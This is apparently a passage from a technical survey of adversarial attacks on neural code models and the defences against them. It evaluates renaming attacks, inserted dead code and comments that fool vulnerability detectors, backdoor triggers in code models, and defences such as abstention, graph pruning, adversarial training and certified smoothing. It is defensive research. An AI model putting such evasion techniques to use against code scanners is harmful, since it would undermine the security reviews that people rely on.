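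Attackers can also start with names that are less likely to look suspicious. Strike, the attack in *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models*, ranks candidate names by their similarity to the original and keeps the closest.

A language model also sometimes keeps a name that it has understood to be wrong. Guzmán Lorenzo (2026), in *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, planted false names in a JavaScript program, such as `attraction` for a force that pushes objects apart, and asked Claude Opus 4.6 to clean up the code. The model corrected false names when the code was readable. When the code was obfuscated, the model kept the false names in all 12 runs of one test, although nine of those runs included instructions to check them. It often described the operation correctly in a comment next to the false name.

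Asking for a fresh implementation worked much better. False names survived in one of five runs on this program and in none of five on another. But a newly written program may behave differently, which would be a serious problem if the task is to find a flaw in the original. The study has one author and covers only two programs, so it is a reason to be cautious about purifiers, but not an estimate of how often they fail.

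### Cleaning up code before a scan

Some attacks on vulnerability detectors insert text that is easy to delete. Sun and colleagues removed comments and preprocessor lines before passing the code to the detector, which reduced the success of the comment, macro and `#ifdef` attacks to zero. Attacks that used renaming or dead branches worked as well as before.

They count the clean-up's effect on unaltered code, where 57 per cent of functions contain comments, as a drawback, though most of the changes in results were harmless or beneficial. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B detected 5 per cent more of the vulnerable functions, and its false alarm rate fell from 11.0 to 9.6 per cent. GPT-4o's false alarm rate fell from 36.2 to 29.8 per cent. Llama's rose slightly, from 16.8 to 18.0 per cent, as did GPT-5-mini's. A practical tool would need to handle `#ifdef` blocks more carefully, since some contain real code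 that only certain builds use.

Sun and colleagues tried randomised smoothing as a defence against renaming. They made five copies of each function, replaced up to two randomly chosen identifiers in each copy with random new names, and took the majority vote of the detector's five answers.

| Model | Success without smoothing | Success with smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5 | 34.6 |
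| CodeAstra | 85.4 | 82.7 |
| StarCoder2 15B | 16.3 | 14.6 |

*Success rate of renaming attacks optimised on each model, in per cent of its detections.*

They conclude that the optimised names withstand small random changes. A simpler explanation is that most copies still contained the attacker's name. In a function with ten identifiers, renaming two at random replaces it in 20 per cent of copies, so the chance that at least three of the five copies lose it is about 6 per cent.

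Renaming every identifier in every copy would always remove the attacker's name, but random names also cause errors. Replacing identifiers with numbered neutral labels would remove it too, and would need only one copy. Sun and colleagues tested neither version, although neutral labels are the most obvious defence against a renaming attack on a vulnerability detector.

A clean-up step protects only against the variation it removes. *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models* (2025) studies a different threat, in which the attacker plants training examples that teach the model to give a wrong answer when code is written in a certain way, called the trigger. Forcing all code into a fixed style had very limited success against this attack. It can help when that style overlaps with the trigger, but a defender usually doesn't know the trigger.

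### Letting the model decline to answer

*Adversarial Robustness for Code* (Bielik and Vechev, 2020) studies type inference, the task of predicting the type of an expression in a program, such as number or string. In its example, renaming a parameter from `hex` to `color` made a network classify a string as a number, although the types had not changed.

They count a case as robust if none of the edits they try leads the network to predict a wrong type. The edits include renaming, dead code, extra function parameters and changed constants. Some of these change what the program does but not the type being predicted. Unlike the DAMP results, their figures cover all cases, including those the network gets wrong without an attack.

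Adversarial training alone improved robustness only a little. GGNN rose from 52.1 to 57.9 per cent, and four other networks gained between 0.2 and 7 points. Bielik and Vechev attribute the small gains to the size of the input, because the networks read whole programs of up to hundreds of lines and an edit anywhere can affect every prediction.

Their first remedy is to let the network abstain. It gets an extra label for "no answer", and the loss for a case with the right type y becomes

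$$-\log\big(o\,p_y+p_{\text{abstain}}\big)$$

The number o sets the reward for a correct guess. If the network's best guess is right with probability q, moving a little probability from "no answer" to that guess lowers the expected loss only if q·o is greater than 1. The guess must therefore be right more than half the time when o = 2, and more than 95 per cent of the time when o = 1.05. Training starts with a high o, so that the network learns to make predictions at all, and then lowers it towards 1. A threshold set after training determines how confident the network must be to answer.

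### Cutting away what a prediction doesn't need

The second remedy is to remove connections that the prediction doesn't need from the program's graph. For example, the type of a call to `parseInt` can be predicted from the function's name and the fact that it has two arguments, without knowing the arguments' names. If no path leads from a variable to the prediction, an attacker cannot change the result by renaming that variable.

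The method finds the necessary connections like this:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each node's embedding and add up the absolute values. Nodes with a large total are relevant to the prediction.
2. Find the cheapest set of edge kinds that still connects every relevant node to the node whose type the network has to predict.
3. Delete all other edges and continue adversarial training on the smaller graphs.
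4. Repeat for as long as the graphs keep shrinking.

Step 2 treats the graph as a network of pipes. A node with a relevance of 0.7 sends out 70 units of flow, which must reach the predicted node. Each kind of edge q has a capacity c_q, and an integer program (an optimisation over whole numbers) minimises the total capacity:

$$\min \sum_q c_q \quad\text{with}\quad 0\le f_{st}\le c_{q(s,t)}$$

Here f_st is the flow from node s to node t, and q(s,t) is the type of edge between them. At every node, the incoming flow plus the node's own contribution must equal the outgoing flow. Edge types that end up with a capacity of 0 carry no flow, so the method deletes them.

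An edge's kind depends on its role and on the syntactic types of its two nodes, such as "identifier" or "call", but never on names. Otherwise an attacker could choose a name that changes which edges the method keeps. An attacker could still add code, because the new code may bring in edges of a kind that the method keeps.

Bielik and Vechev train a chain of networks. The first predicts types only where its confidence is high, and the method writes those types into the program. The next network trains on the remaining cases and can use the added types. For GGNN, the chain had eight networks. A single network made predictions for 17 to 20 per cent of cases, and the chains did so for about 30 per cent.

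### What an answer to 30 per cent of cases is worth

The chains can either abstain when unsure or pass the remaining cases to a final network that always makes a prediction. The table shows both versions for GGNN and for GNT, a graph version of the transformer.

| Version | Right without an attack | Right under every tested edit | Wrong under at least one edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNT, may abstain | 29.3 | 26.4 | 0.02 |
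| GGNN, may abstain | 30.6 | 23.1 | 1.0 |
| GNT, always answers | 86.6 | 62.3 | 37.7 |
| GGNN, always answers | 87.7 | 67.0 | 33.0 |

*Per cent of all cases, calculated from the results of Bielik and Vechev.*

Bielik and Vechev report robustness of 99.98 per cent for GNT and 99.01 per cent for GGNN when the networks may abstain. These figures count abstaining as robust, so a network that never answered would score 100 per cent. The abstaining networks get only about a quarter of cases right under every edit, compared with 67.0 per cent for the GGNN that always answers.

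About 60 per cent of the ordinary GGNN's correct predictions stayed correct under every edit. The full method raised this to 76 per cent and slightly improved accuracy. The main results don't separate the effects of pruning from those of the chain.

The networks may also be answering only the easy cases. Bielik and Vechev have them predict the type of every constant and intermediate expression, including numbers such as `16`, which a program analyser can classify without any learning. If such cases make up much of the 30 per cent they answer, the near-perfect robustness is less impressive than it seems.

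Abstaining works well in a code editor, where a missing type suggestion does little harm. A vulnerability scanner must send the cases it abstains on to a human reviewer, because otherwise an attacker could get code past it by making it abstain. An attacker can also add to the reviewers' workload, since the tested edits made GGNN abstain on 24 per cent of the cases it had previously answered correctly.

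The test attack made up to 1,300 random attempts per case but did not use gradients, so a better search might find more errors. If pruning leaves a prediction dependent on only a few nodes, a tester can run the network on every allowed renaming, instead of searching for an attack, and check that the answer never changes. Bielik and Vechev suggest this kind of proof but do not carry it out.

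## Robust training of pretrained code models, tested by informed attackers

Pretraining trains a code model's encoder, the part of the network that turns a program into vectors, and fine-tuning then adapts the model to a task. Robust training is possible in either stage. The advantage of robust pretraining is that many tasks can share the robust encoder, but fine-tuning changes the encoder's weights and can remove that robustness.

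### Contrastive learning with an attacker

Jia, Srikant and colleagues (2022), in *CLAWSAT*, tried to make both stages robust. Their pretraining uses contrastive learning, which teaches the encoder to give two versions of the same program similar vectors and different programs dissimilar ones. It needs no labels. For a pair of versions P₁ and P₂ with vectors z₁ and z₂, the loss is

$$\ell(P_1,P_2)=-\frac12\sum_{i=1}^{2}\log\frac{\exp(\operatorname{sim}(z_1,z_2)/t)}{\sum_{k\ne i}\exp(\operatorname{sim}(z_i,z_k)/t)}$$

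Here sim is the cosine similarity, k runs over the other programs in the batch, including the partner, and t is a constant that controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. Suppose t is 0.1 and the batch contains one unrelated program, with a similarity of 0.2. If the two versions have a similarity of 0.9, the loss is about 0.001. If an edit lowers their similarity to 0.3, the loss rises to about 0.31.

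ContraCode, an earlier method, made the second version with random edits. Jia and colleagues add a third version, whose new tokens they choose by gradient to move the program's vector as far as possible from the original:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(P,P_{\text{rand}})+\ell(P_{\text{rand}},P_{\text{adv}})\big],\qquad P_{\text{adv}}=\arg\max_{P'}\ell(P,P')$$

This is the min-max objective again, with distance between vectors in place of a wrong answer. They call this stage CLAW.

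Fine-tuning then follows a schedule called staggered adversarial training. The model first trains on all the ordinary batches. Every τ epochs (passes through the data), the procedure also attacks the current model on every batch and trains it on the resulting examples. The full method, CLAWSAT, uses τ = 1. Jia and colleagues suspected that ordinary adversarial training, which attacks the model continually, batch by batch, overwrites what the encoder has learned.

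| Pretraining and fine-tuning | Python summaries | Java summaries | Python completion | Java clones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, ordinary | 33.3 / 26.2 | 38.4 / 29.9 | 56.7 / 53.9 | 67.2 / 64.4 |
| None, adversarial | 33.0 / 32.2 | 37.8 / 34.9 | 55.4 / 55.3 | 66.1 / 65.8 |
| ContraCode, ordinary | 36.3 / 29.0 | 41.4 / 33.0 | 57.7 / 54.8 | 69.3 / 68.9 |
| ContraCode, staggered | 41.0 / 39.8 | 41.3 / 38.1 | 58.0 / 57.0 | 69.5 / 69.1 |
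| CLAW, ordinary | 36.6 / 30.0 | 41.2 / 33.5 | 57.7 / 54.8 | 69.6 / 69.0 |
| CLAW, adversarial | 33.0 / 32.7 | 38.9 / 36.1 | 57.4 / 57.1 | 69.4 / 69.0 |
| CLAW, staggered (CLAWSAT) | 42.1 / 40.7 | 41.8 / 38.8 | 58.8 / 57.2 | 69.7 / 69.3 |

*F1 without an attack / under attack.*

CLAWSAT has the best score in every column. It beats ContraCode on Python summaries by 5.8 points without an attack and 11.7 points under attack. The gains are much smaller on code completion and under half a point on clone detection.

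### The schedule does most of the work

Most of the improvement comes from the fine-tuning schedule. Adding staggered training to ContraCode raises its score on attacked Python summaries by 10.8 points, and replacing ContraCode with CLAW adds only another 0.9. Adversarial pretraining matters more if the encoder's weights stay frozen during fine-tuning. CLAW then scores 19.1 under attack on Python and ContraCode scores 15.5, though both are far below the fully fine-tuned models.

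The weight measurements are consistent with the idea that constant attacks overwrite pretraining. On code summarisation, ordinary adversarial training moved CLAW's encoder weights a distance of 323 from their starting point, compared with 233 for the staggered schedule and 208 for training without attacks.

Part of the gain may simply come from extra training. As printed, the algorithm with τ = 1 makes two full passes per epoch, one over ordinary programs and one over attacked ones. Every method ran for ten epochs, so the staggered models may have had twice as many weight updates as the ones trained without attacks. Giving ordinary fine-tuning 20 epochs would test this.

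Robustness also depended on which edits were used in training. Fine-tuning only against replaced tokens, mostly new names, gave an F1 of about 40 under attack, nearly the same as fine-tuning against all edits. Fine-tuning only against inserted code gave about 35.

Jia and colleagues computed their test attacks with gradients, and CLAWSAT's F1 fell only from 40.7 to 38.1 when the attacker could edit five sites instead of one. But the attack picked its sites at random. They did not test against Srikant and colleagues' stronger attack, which chooses sites and smooths the loss, although the two papers share authors. Their main models were two-layer recurrent networks. On a small transformer, CLAWSAT's advantage over ContraCode on Python summaries shrank to 1.5 points without an attack and 2.7 points under attack.

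### Moving the embeddings instead of the names

An attack during training is much cheaper if it doesn't have to end in a real name. Li, Wu and Zhao (2022), in *Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Code Comprehension*, add a small vector δ directly to the embeddings and look for the one that raises the loss most. Their method, SPACE, repeats the step

$$\delta\leftarrow\Pi_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\Big(\delta+\eta\,\frac{\nabla_\delta J}{\|\nabla_\delta J\|}\Big)$$

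where Π shortens δ to length ε if it has become longer. No search through the vocabulary is necessary, and the method needs no parser beyond what it takes to find the identifiers. Each backward pass also supplies a gradient for the weights, so training can use the intermediate steps as well as the last one.

SPACE imitates a renaming in two respects. It leaves keywords alone, and it gives all occurrences of an identifier the same δ.

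The perturbed embedding will almost never belong to a real name, though. Whether training on such points helps against real names depends on how far those names are from the original. In the invented example used for DAMP, the embedding of `array` is (1, 0), `items` is 0.28 away, and `ttypes` is 1.80 away. With ε = 0.3, training covers `items` and many points that match no name, but not `ttypes`, the name that DAMP would try first. A much larger ε would reach `ttypes` but would also make the model ignore differences between names that it needs to tell apart.

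Li and colleagues fine-tuned CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT to classify functions as defective or not. (They call the data set Defects4J, but the paper they cite introduced Devign, a different one.) Here are the results for GraphCodeBERT:

| Training | Accuracy | MHM | ALERT, greedy | ALERT, genetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.1 | 55.2 | 71.9 | 77.0 |
| Added programs with real edits | 63.5 | 56.2 | 69.9 | 75.9 |
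| Worst δ on every token | 64.5 | 52.4 | 69.3 | 73.5 |
| Random δ, shared by identifier | 65.1 | 50.3 | 65.8 | 69.5 |
| Worst δ, shared by identifier (SPACE) | 66.1 | 44.3 | 61.0 | 65.9 |

*Per cent. The last three columns give attack success rates.*

SPACE lowered every attack's success rate by about 11 points and made the model slightly more accurate. Using random vectors, with the same vector for every occurrence of an identifier, gave 45 to 67 per cent of that reduction, so treating a name as one unit seems to matter about as much as finding the worst direction. ALERT still made the best model misclassify two thirds of the functions it had classified correctly before the attack.

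Li and colleagues tested code search on a fixed set of edited programs. The edits lowered GraphCodeBERT's mean reciprocal rank by 6.6 points after ordinary training and by 2.1 after SPACE training. None of their tests used a gradient attack. That omission matters because training on short jumps probably doesn't protect against DAMP's long ones.

*Enhancing and Reporting Robustness Boundary of Neural Code Models*, by another team, compares SPACE with RoPGen, which trains on programs rewritten in other coding styles. For defect detection with CodeBERT, SPACE lowered the average success rate of three attacks from 42.4 to 27.3 per cent and took 37 minutes to train. RoPGen lowered it to 21.8 per cent but took 39 hours. The methods also differ in ways other than where they make their changes, so the comparison gives only a rough measure of the benefit of training on real edits.

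### Training generators to cope with edits

Robust training has to treat a generator differently from a classifier. If `i` is renamed to `b` in an unfinished loop, a classifier should give the same answer, but a generator should now write `b`. *CodeFort* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) therefore separates edits that should leave the completion unchanged, such as a typo in a comment, from edits that the completion must reflect.

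A second difficulty is that a generator learns by predicting every token in its training text, so training it on programs with typos and dead code also teaches it to write them. CodeFort leaves the typos and dead code in the input but omits their tokens from the loss.

The method adds altered copies to each training batch and compares the model's predictions on the two versions. For each token that the edit did not touch, it penalises the difference between the probabilities:

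$$\sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot\mid\tilde x_{<\tilde u_i})\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid x_{<u_i})\big)$$

Here x is the original program, x̃ is the altered one, and uᵢ and ũᵢ are the positions of the same token in the two programs. D_KL is a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. The pairing is necessary because an inserted line shifts all later tokens. A further term trains the model to make the same predictions when some of the names are hidden.

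Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned CodeGen models of three sizes (350 million, 2 billion and 6 billion parameters) on Python. They tested the models on 1,138 programming problems. For each kind of edit, they used ten altered versions of every problem and counted the worst of the ten results.

| Training of the 6-billion model | No edits | Worst of ten, all kinds | Worst of ten, syntax edits |
|---|---|---|---|
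| None beyond pretraining | 44.3 | 13.7 | 2.2 |
| Fine-tuning on unaltered code | 47.3 | 20.2 | 2.6 |
| Fine-tuning with altered programs | 45.3 | 28.1 | 27.7 |
| CodeFort | 45.5 | 29.6 | 27.7 |

*Correct programs in per cent. Syntax edits include renamed variables.*

CodeFort greatly improves robustness to syntax edits, but simply mixing altered programs into the training data achieves all of that improvement. Averaged over the three models and all kinds of edit, CodeFort raised the worst-case score from 14.8 to 21.7 per cent, and the simple mixture accounts for more than four fifths of that gain. Contrastive learning on whole programs, which resembles ContraCode's approach, barely helped, raising the smallest model's score from 7.5 to 7.8.

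The test edits come from the same collection as the training edits and don't depend on the model, so they measure how well the model handles unlucky wording or formatting. An attacker with gradients would search thousands of names instead of sampling ten edits.

More recent work on generators has the same limitation. *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks* (Liu, Foundjem and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned six models separately on each of 33 data sets, giving 198 models to compare. The task descriptions were altered with typos, synonyms and rephrased sentences. Training on such data usually reduced the performance lost to altered wording by around 4 to 6 per cent and lowered performance on the original tasks by around 1 to 3 per cent. The study assumes an attacker with only black-box access and doesn't rename anything in the code, so it provides little evidence about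 TPIA's optimised comments or the names in NameTrap.

### Attacking the defended model again

To test a defence fairly, an attacker has to know about it and compute a new attack against it. Security researchers call this an adaptive attack. Suppose x_old is an adversarial example computed on the original model, and θ_d are the weights after robust training. Then

$$J(\theta_d,x_{\text{old}},y)\;\le\;\max_{q\in Q^k}J(\theta_d,q(x),y)$$

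as long as x_old is one of the edits in Q^k. A test with stored examples measures the left side, but the attacker cares about the right. The defended model may have learned to resist the stored names while thousands of others still work.

*Detecting LLM-generated Code with Subtle Modification by Adversarial Training* (2025) describes a typical training recipe for a model that recognises AI-written code. The developer trains the model, attacks it on a random 10 per cent of the training programs, and fine-tunes it on a mixture of 70 per cent original and 30 per cent adversarial samples. The adversarial samples are therefore designed to fool the model as it was before fine-tuning. Ramakrishnan and colleagues had already distinguished this kind of data augmentation from robust optimisation, where the search for edits that fool the model continues as its weights change.

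The code-search study by Wang and colleagues shows how much the difference can matter. They fine-tuned CodeT5+ to match each query with its correct code, using snippets attacked for that query as the wrong answers. One version was trained only on these examples, and the other was also trained on ordinary code-search data. They then tested both versions with names computed on the original CodeT5+, names transferred from OASIS, and new names computed on each fine-tuned model.

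| Model | Recall at 5 | Old attack | Attack from OASIS | Fresh attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CodeT5+ | 88.0 | 39.9 | 22.3 | – |
| Attacked pairs only | 42.6 | −22.7 | −15.7 | 7.1 |
| Mixed training | 89.4 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 34.7 |

*Recall at 5 is the percentage of queries with the correct code among the first five results. The attack columns give the rise in similarity times 100.*

Mixed training keeps the quality of the search results and removes 90 per cent of the old attack's effect, but a fresh attack on the mixed model restores the rise in similarity to 87 per cent of its original size. Testing with only the old attacks would therefore overstate the defence. The names computed on the mixed model also work on other models, with a rise of 29.9 on Nomic-embed-code and 22.6 on Voyage-code-3, so the fine-tuned model is still a good surrogate for attacking them.

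The version trained only on attacked pairs resists the fresh attack, but more than half the correct answers have dropped out of its top five. It may have learned to give low scores to code full of query words, which would also push down correct code that shares words with the query. Its low figure of 7.1 is also hard to judge, because the paper doesn't report the gap between the scores of correct and irrelevant code for the fine-tuned models. If that gap is now small, a rise of 7.1 could still change the ranking.

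Wang and colleagues conclude that standard adversarial fine-tuning is insufficient. Their result is strong evidence against training on a fixed set of attacked snippets, but they don't describe recomputing the snippets as the model changed. The min-max objective requires this recomputation, and CLAWSAT does it every epoch. The obvious next experiment is therefore mixed training with recomputed snippets.

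### Which defences have faced a fresh attack

The defences covered so far have passed very different tests:

| Defence | Attack used in the test | Computed against the defence? |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training of code2vec | DAMP | yes |
| Adversarial training of seq2seq and code2seq | gradient-chosen tokens | yes |
| CLAWSAT | gradient-chosen tokens | yes |
| Abstaining and pruning for type inference | up to 1,300 random attempts | yes, without gradients |
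| SPACE | MHM and ALERT | apparently, without gradients |
| CodeFort | worst of ten random alterations | no |
| Outlier filter for code2vec | DAMP | only against the network behind it |
| EP-Shield | stored successful attacks | no |
| Voting over five copies with random names | GCG names | only against the detector behind it |

The high success rates of the defences in the last three rows are weaker evidence of robustness than those in the first three. EP-Shield's figures look better than those for the adversarially trained code2vec, but of the two, only code2vec was tested against an attacker who could respond to the defence.

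Even a fresh attack can be too weak a test. DAMP's search on the trained code2vec was very short, and CLAWSAT's training and testing used the same kind of attack. Srikant and colleagues' test is better because they ran three attacks on each trained network.

A fresh attack can also do worse than an old one if the search gets stuck, as it did on some of the vulnerability detectors. A careful tester would run both and count the defence as broken if either works.

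### Can anyone prove that renaming will fail?

A certified defence comes with a proof that no edit within a stated limit can change the model's answer. The usual method for images is randomised smoothing, which takes a vote over the model's answers on altered copies of the input, as Sun and colleagues tried against renaming. *On-the-fly Improving Performance of Deep Code Models via Input Denoising* (2023) adapted it to code by renaming a limited number of identifiers, and used it to spot programs that a model has probably misjudged.

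*Enhancing and Reporting Robustness Boundary of Neural Code Models* goes further and presents EnBecome as the first certified defence for code models. The idea behind its proof is easiest to see if each copy hides most of the names completely. Suppose a program has h identifiers, and each copy shows k of them, chosen at random, and masks the rest. If the attacker renames r identifiers, some copies show none of the changed names and are identical to copies of the original program. The share of copies that do show a changed name is

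$$\Delta=1-\binom{h-r}{k}\Big/\binom{h}{k}$$

The attack can change the model's answer only on those copies. If the model answers correctly on a share g of the original program's copies, it still answers correctly on a share of at least g − Δ after the attack, so the vote stays correct whenever g − Δ is greater than one half. With ten identifiers, one visible name per copy and g = 0.9, Δ is r/10, so the attacker can rename any three identifiers without changing the result.

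One of the two problems with EnBecome's own proof is that it subtracts g·Δ instead of Δ, which would certify four renamings in the example. This assumes the model is right equally often on the copies that show the changed names and on the rest. If the model was right on all the copies that show the changed names, four renamings could make it wrong on 40 per cent of all copies and leave a tie.

The bigger problem is that EnBecome inserts, replaces or deletes random characters in names instead of masking them, turning `env` into `enQv`, for example. If an attacker renames `array` to `ttypes`, EnBecome might change that to `ttypQes`, which is still nothing like an altered `array`. Copies of the original and attacked programs are then never identical, so the proof fails at its central step. The paper reports that the average program in defect detection is provably safe against changes to 1.63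 of its 6.55 identifiers, but the proof doesn't establish this for the method the paper describes.

EnBecome may still be useful in practice. With 100 copies per program, it lowered the average success rate of three attacks on CodeBERT from 42.4 to 9.7 per cent without reducing accuracy. Each prediction took 0.7 seconds instead of about 0.01. But the attacks appear to have targeted the undefended model. An informed attacker would choose names that work on average over many random copies, which takes more computation but uses the same gradients.

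A much simpler version does have a valid guarantee. If k = 0, every copy hides all the names and Δ is always zero. This is the masking defence that Yefet and colleagues tested on code2vec. The guarantee covers only renaming, and masking lowered F1 by about 10 points. Showing a few names per copy might recover some of that F1 and still allow a proof, but EnBecome doesn't test this.
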